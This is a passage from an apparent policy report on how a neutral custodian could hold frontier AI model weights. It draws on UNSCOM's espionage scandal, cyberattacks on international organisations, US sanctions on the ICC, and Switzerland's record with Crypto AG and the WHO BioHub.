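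In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the scanners with automatic receivers that relayed the traffic to the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals-intelligence service. The US government allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, who recalled in Duelfer and Sutterlin's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that he was on secondment from the State Department. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA sent back partial ones. UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and inspect the raw material.

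The other operation was far more damaging. Gellman (1999) described it in the Washington Post on 2 March, citing classified documents and unnamed government employees. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained these stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. At least two of the technicians worked for the CIA's clandestine service.

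This traffic was useless for finding forbidden weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. American officials told Gellman that they wanted their own source because they could not rely on a multinational body to continue unchanged. They had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspection but thought they were unlikely to be discovered.

### What officials admitted and denied

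US officials confirmed the scanner operation within days of the first press reports in January 1999. They said it existed to help UNSCOM and that anything else it picked up was a bonus. They also acknowledged that Washington had kept material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government, though they said the material had little value. Until then they had denied using such intelligence for American purposes.

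Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, went further. He told Lynch (1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*) that the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw, "bullied" its way into control and then given UNSCOM no briefings on what it collected. US officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter and had taken over the equipment because carrying it endangered inspectors. Ritter knew the operation's early years at first hand, but his account of the later period deserves more caution because he could not have known everything that Butler received.

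Butler called the claim that he had handed the operation to the Americans "completely false" and insisted that UNSCOM had never spied for anyone. Newspapers reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped US intelligence, but his spokesman said Annan had no such evidence (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker in one respect, because the US government never confirmed them in the reporting of the time. On 7 January a senior official had assured journalists that everyone the United States placed at UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. When Gellman asked again before publishing his March report, spokesmen for the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA declined to repeat any categorical denial. Annan, Butler and Ekeus said they had known nothing about the antennas, according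 to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Gellman's account is detailed and probably right, but it rests on anonymous sources.

### UNSCOM's replacement

The inspections had ended before the newspaper reports appeared. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts that Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring of known sites in October. UNSCOM's staff left that December, just before American and British air strikes. But the reports made it much harder for the same commission to go back, because Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying and the American press was now supplying evidence. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term.

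In March a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, advised UNSCOM to employ inspectors directly wherever it could. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from the inspection bodies themselves, UNSCOM and the IAEA. On 17 December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour and none against, while Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*.

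The organisational plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000) seems meant to correct problems at its predecessor, UNSCOM. The UN would pay the staff and recruit them from as many countries as possible. The chairman could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances. Only the chairman and a single office would receive intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC would send nothing back except questions and requests for clarification. Former UNSCOM staff had to compete for the new jobs, and about two thirds of the professionals had already left.

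UNMOVIC did not begin inspecting until 2002, and its own review found that Iraq had resumed forbidden missile work while the inspectors were away. American spying helped cause that gap, but so did Iraq's refusal to cooperate and quarrels among the Council's permanent members. Even a much shorter interruption would be serious for a weight escrow, since a deposit can lose most of its value within months.

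### What the borrowed experts achieved

There is a good case that UNSCOM could not have done its job any other way. Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999) credits it with destroying or accounting for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. UNSCOM also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents, and uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995. The panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's forbidden weapons programmes was gone.

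The Washington Institute, a US think tank, called UNSCOM's ability to keep sensitive information confidential a "crucial source of success", because governments knew a lot about Iraq's purchases abroad but were at first reluctant to share that information. The Council on Foreign Relations describes UNMOVIC as a weaker body that could not share classified information with intelligence agencies.

UNMOVIC still received a great deal of help. In autumn 2002 the CIA set up a team of 12 to 18 people from four US intelligence agencies to support the new inspections, according to *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, part of a US Senate report. A body can therefore employ its own staff and still accept intelligence, as long as it sends none back. But UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's files, so its record doesn't show that an independent commission could have started from nothing in 1991. The hidden antennas,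 the most harmful part of the American involvement, did nothing for disarmament, so UNSCOM could have been just as effective without them.

### What Article 100 can enforce

Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC's staff to serve under Article 100 of the UN Charter. Under that article, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government "or from any other authority external to the Organization". Member states also promise to respect the international character of the staff's duties and not to try to influence the staff.

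A promise alone would have changed little. Ekeus told Lynch that UNSCOM's inspectors had already signed contracts pledging never to reveal their findings to their governments or the public. The UN can discipline or dismiss its own employees if they take outside instructions. It could send a seconded officer home, but he would return to his army and might be promoted there.

Article 100 sets no penalty for a government that violates it and provides no way to uncover a secret agent. The UN has no criminal court, so it would have to rely on national prosecutors, who might work for the government that sent the agent. The Amorim panel wanted every employee to sign an enforceable agreement, but conceded that this would need the full cooperation of member states.

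Direct employment doesn't protect an agency from suspicion either. The IAEA hires its own inspectors under a similar rule in its statute, yet Iranian officials have accused it since 2025 of passing information about their nuclear programme to Israel. The accusation gained force that June, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites a day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iranian media published documents they described as captured Israeli files. The agency rejects the charge, and no independent investigation appears to have confirmed it. Iran's parliament nevertheless voted within two weeks of the attack to suspend cooperation with the inspectors. A custodian accused of leaking might lose its depositors well before anyone established the facts, so it would need access logs that an outside auditor trusted by both sides could examine quickly.

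A custodian outside the UN system would have to write its own version of Article 100. The wording of the first part would already cover a developer, as "any other authority". The second part binds only states, but a developer could make the same promise in its deposit contract and agree to pay a large sum if it broke that promise. This would be a stronger remedy than the Charter provides against governments.

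### How much expertise a custodian needs

Few people outside the developers can build a frontier model, but a custodian does not need to build one. Many more engineers at cloud companies, universities and public institutes can load and run a very large model. A custodian could also train its own staff on open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without anyone's permission. The scarcest skill is telling a genuine frontier model from a subtly weakened one.

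A custodian needs that skill for only a few days at a time. UNMOVIC kept a roster of specialists, trained them in advance, and put them on UN contracts when it called them up. A custodian could do the same for each new deposit, which might mean four or five visits a year for a developer that updates its model every 12 weeks. The visiting experts would test the weights in a sealed room, on the custodian's machines, and leave before permanent staff took over the encrypted copy. A roster would not be enough for a running service.

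The depositor's engineers should explain how to load the model, but they should not certify it or have access to a rival's model in the same vault. The US government might want a loaned engineer to give it early warning of a release so that it could prevent one, or, if the custodian ran a service, to let it read what foreign ministries were asking the model. Reading those queries would be very close to what Gellman described in Iraq. The government would have little reason to use a loaned engineer to steal an American company's weights.

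Gellman's report also suggests that technicians need watching at least as closely as experts, because the people with the best opportunity to spy were those who installed and serviced the relay stations. A custodian that screened its AI researchers but let a friendly government supply its servers would repeat UNSCOM's mistake. Buying servers independently helps, but an intelligence agency can secretly own a supplier, as the CIA did with a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

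### Safeguards against divided loyalties

Direct employment is the most useful safeguard, but skilled staff would be expensive. If a custodian paid 30 specialists $500,000 each, an illustrative salary that leading AI companies often exceed, it would spend $15 million a year, about twice the IAEA fuel bank's annual budget. A smaller permanent team with a roster of specialists to call on looks more realistic. Its members should also have to sell any shares in AI developers, since an engineer can leave a company and still profit from its success.

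Mixing nationalities makes it harder for one government to control the work, provided that every team is mixed. UNSCOM was multinational as a whole, but American technicians ran the camera relays. US export controls are also an obstacle to mixed teams. The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a Brazilian engineer at the custodian might need an American licence just to examine an American model. The depositor's government should approve the whole team's access when it approves the deposit. Otherwise, it could later disable the custodian by withdrawing one engineer's permission.

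A two-person rule would stop anyone from opening or copying the weights alone. It works well against a lone thief only if the second person understands what the first is doing and is free to object. UNSCOM's director of operations, the US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer behind the relay system, who disclosed very little about his work. The US government eventually recalled Moore. UNSCOM's own technicians noticed strange bursts of radio transmission when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not identify the source. The two people should therefore come from different countries and share no employer, and neither one's government should be able to recall them.

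Limits on returning to a former employer are probably the weakest of these measures. A custodian could bar its staff from working for any depositor for a year after they leave, and pay them during that time. But the field moves so fast that few good engineers would accept a long absence, and California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to compete. A ban also wouldn't address loyalty to a country. A ban makes most sense for the few people who have seen several companies' models, and six months might be enough for much of what they know to go out of date.

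A custodian that held only a share of a key would avoid much of the problem, because its staff would never see a model. Someone would still have to check the weights before encryption, but a temporary team working for all the holders could do that.

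## Cyberattacks on international organizations

A custodian that hires all its own engineers and watches them closely could still lose the weights to a remote attacker. Since 2019, hackers have broken into networks at the UN, the Red Cross, the International Criminal Court and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These were mostly office networks, which are harder to defend than a vault that rarely opens. But the same kind of institution would write the vault's rules and pay for its guards, so its security habits matter.

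### The United Nations and the Red Cross

Hackers entered UN networks in Geneva and Vienna in July 2019. The UN noticed in August and told very few people. According to *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (Inquirer Technology, 2020), an Associated Press story, an internal report of 20 September listed 42 compromised servers, three of which belonged to the UN human rights office, and 25 suspicious ones. The report was later leaked to the news outlet The New Humanitarian. The hackers reached the accounts of domain administrators, who control every user account in their part of the network, and erased the logs that would have shown what they took.

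Six days after that report, the UN emailed its staff about "infrastructure maintenance work". The New Humanitarian made the attack public on 29 January 2020. At that day's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric called the attack well resourced but "not a landmark event". He said the Geneva server held only test data, and that the people who needed to know about the attack had been told. In emailed answers to the Associated Press, however, he called it serious and said it had compromised core infrastructure.

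The UN insisted that the hackers had seen lists of user accounts but nothing sensitive, RFE/RL reported. The logs were gone, so it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of this. The UN did not blame anyone for the attack. Its technicians changed passwords and rebuilt 20 machines.

Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the leaked report, thought the attack looked like espionage but not the work of a top team, because the attackers erased logs and the best agencies edit them instead. If he was right, the people who took over the UN's administrator accounts were less skilled than those a weight vault would have to keep out.

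The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was much more open about its own breach. It confirmed the intrusion on 18 January 2022 and announced it the next day in *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The hackers accessed personal details of more than 515,000 people, including detainees and families looking for missing relatives. According to Fox 2 Detroit's *Red Cross cyber attack exposed data on 515,000 vulnerable people*, a contractor in Switzerland stored the data, which came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies.

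According to the ICRC (2022), the hackers entered its systems on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw that it had not yet patched. They used code written for those particular servers, most of which the anti-malware software missed. The ICRC discovered the intrusion about 70 days later, after installing better monitoring, and declined to guess who was responsible. It then introduced two-factor logins, changed how it handles software flaws, and had outside testers attack the rebuilt systems before putting them back online.

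The hackers could read the data despite its encryption because they had disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators. Encrypted weights would be just as exposed if anyone on the custodian's ordinary network could unlock them.

Seventy days is fairly quick to detect a breach of this kind, for which the ICRC cites an average of 212 days. It is too slow for model weights, because a thief could copy them in an afternoon. Seventy days is also most of the time that separated Fable 5 from Fable 5.1. Monitoring would let a custodian warn the depositor of a theft, but the custodian would have to prevent the theft to keep the model secret.

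### The criminal court and the IMF

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and genocide, noticed unusual activity on its systems in September 2023 and announced it within days. A month later it said the attack was targeted, sophisticated and intended for espionage. It could not say who was responsible, and promised to contact anyone whose data was found to be compromised. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin that March, which gave Russia a motive but does not prove it was responsible. In June 2025 the court detected a second sophisticated attack, which it said it had contained. It again announced the attack within days. The court did not disclose how long the intruders had access to its systems in either attack.

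The IMF's incident looks smaller. The fund detected it on 16 February 2024 and disclosed it on 15 March, saying that intruders had compromised 11 email accounts. It secured the accounts, found no sign that the intruders had gone further, and did not say who was responsible.

These organisations took between one day and five months to tell the public, and the UN did so only after a leak. A depositor would need to know within hours that its model might have been stolen, but an international body has no general duty to report a breach to its host country's authorities. The legal immunity that helps a custodian resist a letter like the one Anthropic received in June would also make it easier to hide a theft. The deposit contract should therefore set a deadline for reporting a breach to the depositor and the beneficiary states, and require the custodian to keep a copy of its logs that its own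 administrators cannot erase.

### Spending and staff in the UN system

The Joint Inspection Unit, an independent oversight body within the UN system, reviewed the cybersecurity of UN agencies, including the IAEA, in 2020 and 2021. Its report, *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy, 2021), quotes an estimate that less than 1% of UN spending went on information technology and less than 1% of that on information security, compared with an industry average of around 7%. At those rates, an agency with a budget of $1 billion would spend less than $100,000 a year on information security, which might not pay for one experienced specialist.

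The inspectors warn that any total is unreliable because agencies spread these costs over many budget lines. Most agencies also told them that spending had risen. But even ten times the estimate would be only $1 million, a tenth of what an attacker at RAND's fourth security level spends on a single operation.

Staffing was similarly thin. At least 16 of the agencies had dedicated specialists, though in some cases this meant one person working part-time. Another ten left security mainly to IT officers with other duties. The head of security usually reported to the head of IT, who is under pressure to deliver systems quickly and cheaply. Several agencies checked their systems for known flaws once a year or less.

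UN agencies often share buildings, servers or data centres, so an intruder who breaks into one agency can reach another. A custodian that rented space in a shared UN data centre might be no safer than the tenant with the weakest security. Earlier attempts to introduce common security benchmarks had failed for lack of support, and no single body was in charge of improving security across the UN system.

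Agencies also understated past cyberattacks in their responses to the inspectors. They generally rated the impact of past incidents as minor or insignificant, yet 11 confirmed that a major attack had affected their operations. Others publicly known to have suffered such attacks did not mention them. Anyone choosing a custodian should hire skilled outsiders to attack the candidate's systems instead of relying on a questionnaire.

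The inspectors asked each agency to report to its governing body by 2022 on its defences, and proposed a trust fund for shared security services. The Secretary-General referred the review to the General Assembly that June in a note (United Nations, 2022). The UN's computing centre, which supplies many of the shared services, now claims on its page *cybersecurity solutions* to support 90 partners. This is the centre's own count and does not measure how well its clients are protected.

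Some agencies may have much stronger security today than in 2021. But RAND's higher levels require a different kind of protection, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few tightly isolated machines and having expert teams attack them regularly. A custodian would need the money and expertise to do this before it accepted its first deposit, and an ordinary UN budget is unlikely to provide either.

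### The attack that Dutch intelligence stopped

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The officers had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Britain. The Dutch, helped by British intelligence, seized the equipment and expelled the men the same day, before they could get into the network.

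The Dutch government made the case public in October 2018 and blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denied the accusation and described the visit as routine. The United States charged the four men the same day, and the EU imposed sanctions on them in 2020. The OPCW said it had seen more hostile cyber activity since the start of 2018 and had taken steps against it. Its member states later set up a special fund for its security.

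The best argument for putting a vault in a country with a strong intelligence service is that the service can help identify attackers. Officials at several UN agencies told Flores Callejas and colleagues that they lacked the means to do this reliably and thought it was not worth the cost. The UN's lawyers also confirmed to the same inspectors that a host state's duty to protect an organisation's property and archives extends to its digital files. A custodian could write that duty into its host-state agreement and name the service responsible.

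However, the Dutch had strong reasons to stop Russia, and a host may be less willing to confront an ally. In May 2024 The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence had intercepted the communications of ICC officials for years, even though the same Dutch services were nearby. Israel rejected the report. If a vault held American models for European use, its host would probably protect it well against Russia or China, but could not be relied on to catch the US National Security Agency. The host's own intelligence service could also break in, since it would know the vault well enough to defend it.

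### US sanctions and the court's software

A supplier can disable a custodian without hacking it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the ICC's investigations of American and Israeli conduct. The first person named was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order bars Americans from providing services to those sanctioned. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

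Microsoft disputed the impression this gave, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection" from Microsoft services. These statements are consistent with the Associated Press report that one man lost his email, but they do not make clear who disconnected him. Microsoft later told The New York Times that it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations, and that four ICC judges sanctioned in June had kept their accounts.

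The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported the plan in October 2025, and the court confirmed it. An organisation can run open-source software on its own machines without a supplier's continuing permission, but it still needs someone to maintain the software.

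After the 2023 attack, the court said it would strengthen its defences partly by moving faster to cloud technology. This was reasonable, since experts told Flores Callejas and colleagues that the big cloud companies probably protected data better than any single UN agency could. The inspectors also worried about so much UN data ending up with a few technology giants. A cloud contract protects an organisation from hackers but gives the cloud company's government more power over it. Only one agency in the review had taken a particularly sensitive set of data off the cloud completely, and it could afford to run its own alternative.

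A weight custodian should copy that agency, because the government most likely to want to block a release also has authority over most of the cloud industry. Email is the most visible dependence, but a custodian could also lose its bank, the maintenance contract for its servers, or the online service that checks its software licences. American suppliers might withdraw out of caution even if the sanctions did not clearly require it.

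The custodian could rehearse losing its American suppliers once a year by switching off every service from an American company for a week and trying to complete a test release. A locked vault with its own machines and paper procedures should pass. A running service might work for a while, since installed chips keep computing, but it would lose spare parts and security updates and become easier to hack each month.

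### Why a vault is easier to defend than an office

An office has to receive email, run websites and let thousands of people log in from home. A locked vault needs none of this and could have a dozen authorised users, no internet connection and four or five openings a year for new deposits. Hackers got into the UN and the ICRC through flaws in software on connected networks, and a hacker abroad could not have reached the same software in an offline vault.

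Other custodians might not be more secure than an international body. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, and a US government review board found that Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key. The National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in 2016. Both organisations had far more money and expertise than the UN. It would be unfair to reject an international custodian for having been hacked without checking whether the developer that already holds the weights has been hacked too.

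Offline machines can still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably arrived on a USB stick. Malware could enter a weight vault in a similar way through the deposit itself, which comes with software that the custodian has to run. The staff should examine that software on separate machines and wipe them afterwards.

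Attackers could also exploit the access given to visiting experts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops with evaluators, AI developers and security specialists to identify the risks of letting outsiders test a closed model. These include outright theft, stolen login details and access that persists after the work has ended. The risks are real, although Google supported the project and developers have a commercial interest in limiting outside access. A custodian would hold the complete weights, whereas many outside testers can only query a model. It should therefore give visiting experts new credentials for each deposit and cancel those credentials when the experts leave.

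The office would need protection even if the vault were perfect. Its files would show who holds the keys and when the vault next opens. An intruder who gained an administrator's account, as intruders at the UN did, could also send a convincing release order in the director's name. Staff should open the vault only on instructions confirmed in person or through a separate system dedicated to that purpose.

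Limiting how fast data can leave the testing room could also slow down a thief. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a similar restriction on the connections between groups of AI chips, so that they can answer text queries but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. If testing a deposit produced 10 million tokens of text, or about 40 megabytes, and the room's only outgoing line could carry just 40 megabytes a day, leaking 1 terabyte would take more than 68 years.

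That works much less well for a running service. The service in the earlier example handles roughly 400 gigabytes of text a day. Even if only half is output, a thief who managed to disguise the weights as answers could steal a terabyte in five days. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the secure modes of existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. The custodian most likely to get a deposit would therefore also be the hardest to secure.

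### How AI changes the standard

AI lets an attacker do more with the staff, time and money that RAND's levels assume. Researchers at Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, some of them unnoticed for decades.

Finding a flaw is still far from stealing the weights, but attackers can benefit from AI without full automation. If, for illustration, AI let each specialist do the work of five, 20 people could carry out an operation for which RAND assumed 100. Criminal groups could then attempt operations that used to require a state, and a vault that met the fourth security level in 2024 might no longer meet it. A custodian should have testers recheck its rating with every new deposit, using the strongest models they can get.

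AI also shortens the time available to install security fixes. The hackers who broke into the ICRC used a flaw for which a fix had been available for about two months. When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, and AI can do much of that work quickly. Annual checks like those the UN inspectors found would be dangerously infrequent for any connected system that could affect a release of the weights. The custodian would have to install critical fixes within a day or disconnect the machine until it has.

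Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but the most capable models for this work come mainly from the companies whose weights the custodian would hold, and the US government could cut off access to them during the dispute that triggers a release. The deposited model is a good substitute, so the deposit agreement should allow the custodian to run it on isolated machines to test its own defences.

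## Switzerland as a neutral custodian

A state could pay for stronger protection than an ordinary UN budget allows, and it already has police, courts and an intelligence service. Switzerland is the obvious candidate. Other countries have recognised its neutrality since 1815, its universities have trained a large AI model on a national supercomputer, and a Swiss government laboratory already stores dangerous material for an international body. But Swiss neutrality is mainly a commitment to stay out of wars, and a custodian of model weights is more likely to face pressure through tariffs, export licences and quiet requests between intelligence services.

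### The law and the policy of neutrality

The few binding rules of neutrality date from the Hague Conventions of 1907. According to *Neutrality* (2026), a page by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), a neutral state must stay out of wars between other states and keep its territory closed to both sides. It may not give either side military support, such as war goods from state-owned stocks, and it must treat both sides equally in private exports of military equipment. In return, the warring states must respect its territory.

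Everything else is policy, which the government can adapt to circumstances. In Corriere del Ticino's *Switzerland and sanctions*, the historian Sacha Zala points out that the Swiss invented many of the rules they take for international law, including their restrictions on arms exports.

The June 2026 cutoff was not a war, so the law of neutrality would neither have obliged Switzerland to release the weights nor stopped it from doing so. That law could become an obstacle if the beneficiary state went to war. Weights that help an army plan or find software flaws might count as military support, especially if they came from a copy that the Swiss state owned. The 1907 conventions don't mention AI, so lawyers would have to settle the question during a crisis.

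In 2022, the Swiss government refused to let Germany send Ukraine anti-aircraft ammunition that Germany had bought from Switzerland years earlier. A European state relying on a Swiss custodian should get a written answer in advance on whether it would still receive the weights in wartime.

### The case for Switzerland

Switzerland has long done jobs that rivals do not trust each other to do. Its diplomats have represented American interests in Iran since 1980. It is also the depositary of the Geneva Conventions (Swiss government, 2024), so it keeps the original texts and records which states have joined. A depositary has almost no discretion, and a custodian of model weights should also have as little discretion as possible.

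Switzerland's politics are unusually stable. The largest parties govern together in the seven-member Federal Council, whose make-up changes slowly. Companies also value the location. Microsoft, for example, chose Switzerland for a backup repository of the code behind its European services.

Switzerland has more technical competence than any existing international agency. The Alps supercomputer in Lugano has about 10,750 advanced Nvidia chips. The running service in the earlier example would need 3,700 chips at peak hours, about a third of the machine. Researchers already use that capacity, so a custodian would need its own chips, but Switzerland clearly has people who can run hardware on this scale.

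Some of those people also built Apertus, a model that the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne released in 2025 with its weights, training data and methods. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 40 times larger, so Apertus is far from the frontier, but its developers would know how to load a deposited model and look for signs that someone had weakened it. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in Zurich, though engineers borrowed from them would have the same divided loyalties as any other loaned expert.

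Switzerland is also trying to become a centre of AI diplomacy. Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the Swiss government plans to hold the next global AI summit there in 2027. A custodian's founding agreement could be negotiated at these meetings, but hosting them does not commit Switzerland to holding anyone's weights. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from a Geneva foundation, suggests three ways to widen access: adapting open models to local needs, sharing regional computing centres, and funding open models like Apertus as public goods. None requires a custodian, and a country that can manage with open models has less reason to want an escrow.

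Switzerland could probably build a vault to RAND's highest security level if somebody paid for it, but it has not yet shown that it can defend one. Hackers spent more than a year inside the network of RUAG, a state-owned Swiss defence company, before the authorities discovered them in 2016. They took about 23 gigabytes of data.

### The pathogen store at Spiez

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its BioHub in 2021 because countries were exchanging samples of the COVID-19 virus through separate deals, each with its own paperwork. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, became the first storage site under a May 2021 agreement, according to Health Policy Watch's *The WHO BioHub Facility's Pilot Test Achieves a Turnaround Rate*.

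A country that wants to share a virus signs a standard agreement with WHO, then fills in a short form for each sample, stating what recipients may do with it. The laboratory grows more of the virus, sequences both the original and the new material, tests for contamination and freezes the result in small portions. A foreign laboratory that wants a sample signs a second standard agreement and completes a safety and security checklist for WHO to assess. A specialist courier then delivers the sample.

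According to WHO (2024), 19 countries and territories had signed at least one of the two agreements by May 2023. The BioHub had received ten shipments, sent 20, and shared 44 samples. Delivery took an average of 35 days from a country's first expression of interest, with only three of those days spent on transport. Shipping had cost $101,000 in total, and the laboratory's work cost roughly 650,000 Swiss francs a year.

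Deposits seem to have slowed since then. The catalogue WHO published in October 2025 has 67 entries. Going by their reference numbers, 43 date from 2021 and 2022 and only three from 2025. Of the 67, 58 are variants of the COVID-19 virus, seven are mpox, and the other two are the MERS and Oropouche viruses.

Viruses resemble model weights more closely than uranium does. The depositor keeps the original, and the custodian can make as many copies as it needs and checks each deposit before offering it to anyone. WHO also found that agreements signed in advance made sharing faster, which supports certifying beneficiary states before a cutoff.

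However, the BioHub pilot covered only COVID-19, so WHO had to turn down requests to share mpox virus through the system when mpox spread internationally in 2022. WHO also never drafted a planned third agreement because countries had not settled how to share the benefits of the samples. A weight custodian whose founding agreement named particular models or uses could likewise be unable to accept a new model.

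Countries contribute to the BioHub because they want it to pass their samples on, so Spiez has apparently never had to send one out against a depositor's wishes. Its work is good evidence of Swiss competence but little evidence of how Switzerland would handle pressure. The laboratory has attracted hostile attention, though. According to the Dutch government, the four Russian officers caught outside the OPCW in 2018 planned to travel on to Spiez, which had been working on the Skripal case.

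### Crypto AG

For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments. Rodriguez's *Operation RUBICON* puts the number of customer states at more than 120. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, and it sold many customers machines whose codes the owners could break. The Germans left at the end of 1993, and the Americans continued until 2018.

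Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020. The best account of the Swiss side is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. It found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weak machines. The service kept this secret and collected technical details so that it could read the messages too, later with American consent.

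The Swiss intelligence service found out in 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG, but when the federal police investigated the company in 1994, the service told them it had no evidence of this. In 2017 the head of the service was confronted with clear evidence but refused to accept it in writing. No defence minister knew until August 2019, and the parliamentary delegation that oversaw the service had heard nothing either.

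GPDel concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for the company's activities, but that the cooperation was lawful. Swiss law allowed the intelligence service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to spy on other countries. This is a concern for any custodian based in Switzerland, because its most likely attackers include agencies that work closely with the Swiss service.

Experts disagree about whether the operation violated neutrality. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly did, because Switzerland had helped America spy on potential enemies. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel replied that the question only matters if the authorities knew. The Swiss Federal Council denied any breach of the Hague Convention in its formal reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), and added that hardly any other states had reacted and that the affair had not harmed Switzerland's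 credibility. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that its credibility was unharmed, since governments rarely disclose that someone has been reading their messages.

The pressure in this case was hidden, and the Swiss service gained useful intelligence by staying quiet. A foreign agency that wanted to spy on a weight custodian could make the service a similar offer, and the ministers who signed the host-state agreement might never hear about it.

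That agreement should therefore forbid Swiss intelligence from working with any foreign agency inside the custodian. The Swiss Federal Council has agreed to define which intelligence activities it must know about and which it must approve, but a general rule is no substitute for a ban. Depositors and beneficiary states should also be able to inspect the custodian's equipment. GPDel believed that the Swiss government never received weak machines from Crypto AG, and thought it important that Swiss experts could examine and even influence the designs. Most foreign customers could not.

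### Sanctions on Russia and the 2026 neutrality vote

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Swiss government at first promised only to stop Russians from using Switzerland to evade EU sanctions. On 28 February, after a few days of domestic debate (Népszava, *Rossz hírt kapott Orbán Viktor és Vlagyimir Putyin Svájcból*), it adopted most of those sanctions itself. The EU, the United States and much of the Swiss public had pressed for this. Nobody needed to make a formal threat, because Switzerland risked becoming known as the place where sanctioned Russians kept their money.

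The Swiss government argues that economic sanctions are not military participation and so do not violate neutrality. Russia disagreed and put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries in March. In August it refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. Russia has applied this objection selectively, since its negotiators came to Geneva for talks with Ukraine and the United States in February 2026.

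A custodian run by the Swiss state would have had to follow its government's change of policy within four days, and any release to a sanctioned beneficiary would have become illegal. This would matter little for an escrow of American weights meant for Europeans, who might even be reassured that Switzerland sided with the EU. But it would make Switzerland a poor custodian for a scheme that also included Russia, and China might wonder whether it would be sanctioned next.

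The decision also led to a national vote on an initiative, backed by the Swiss People's Party, to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. The initiative would have barred most cooperation with military alliances and sanctions on countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures against sanctions evasion, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Moscow urged Swiss voters to support it, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*.

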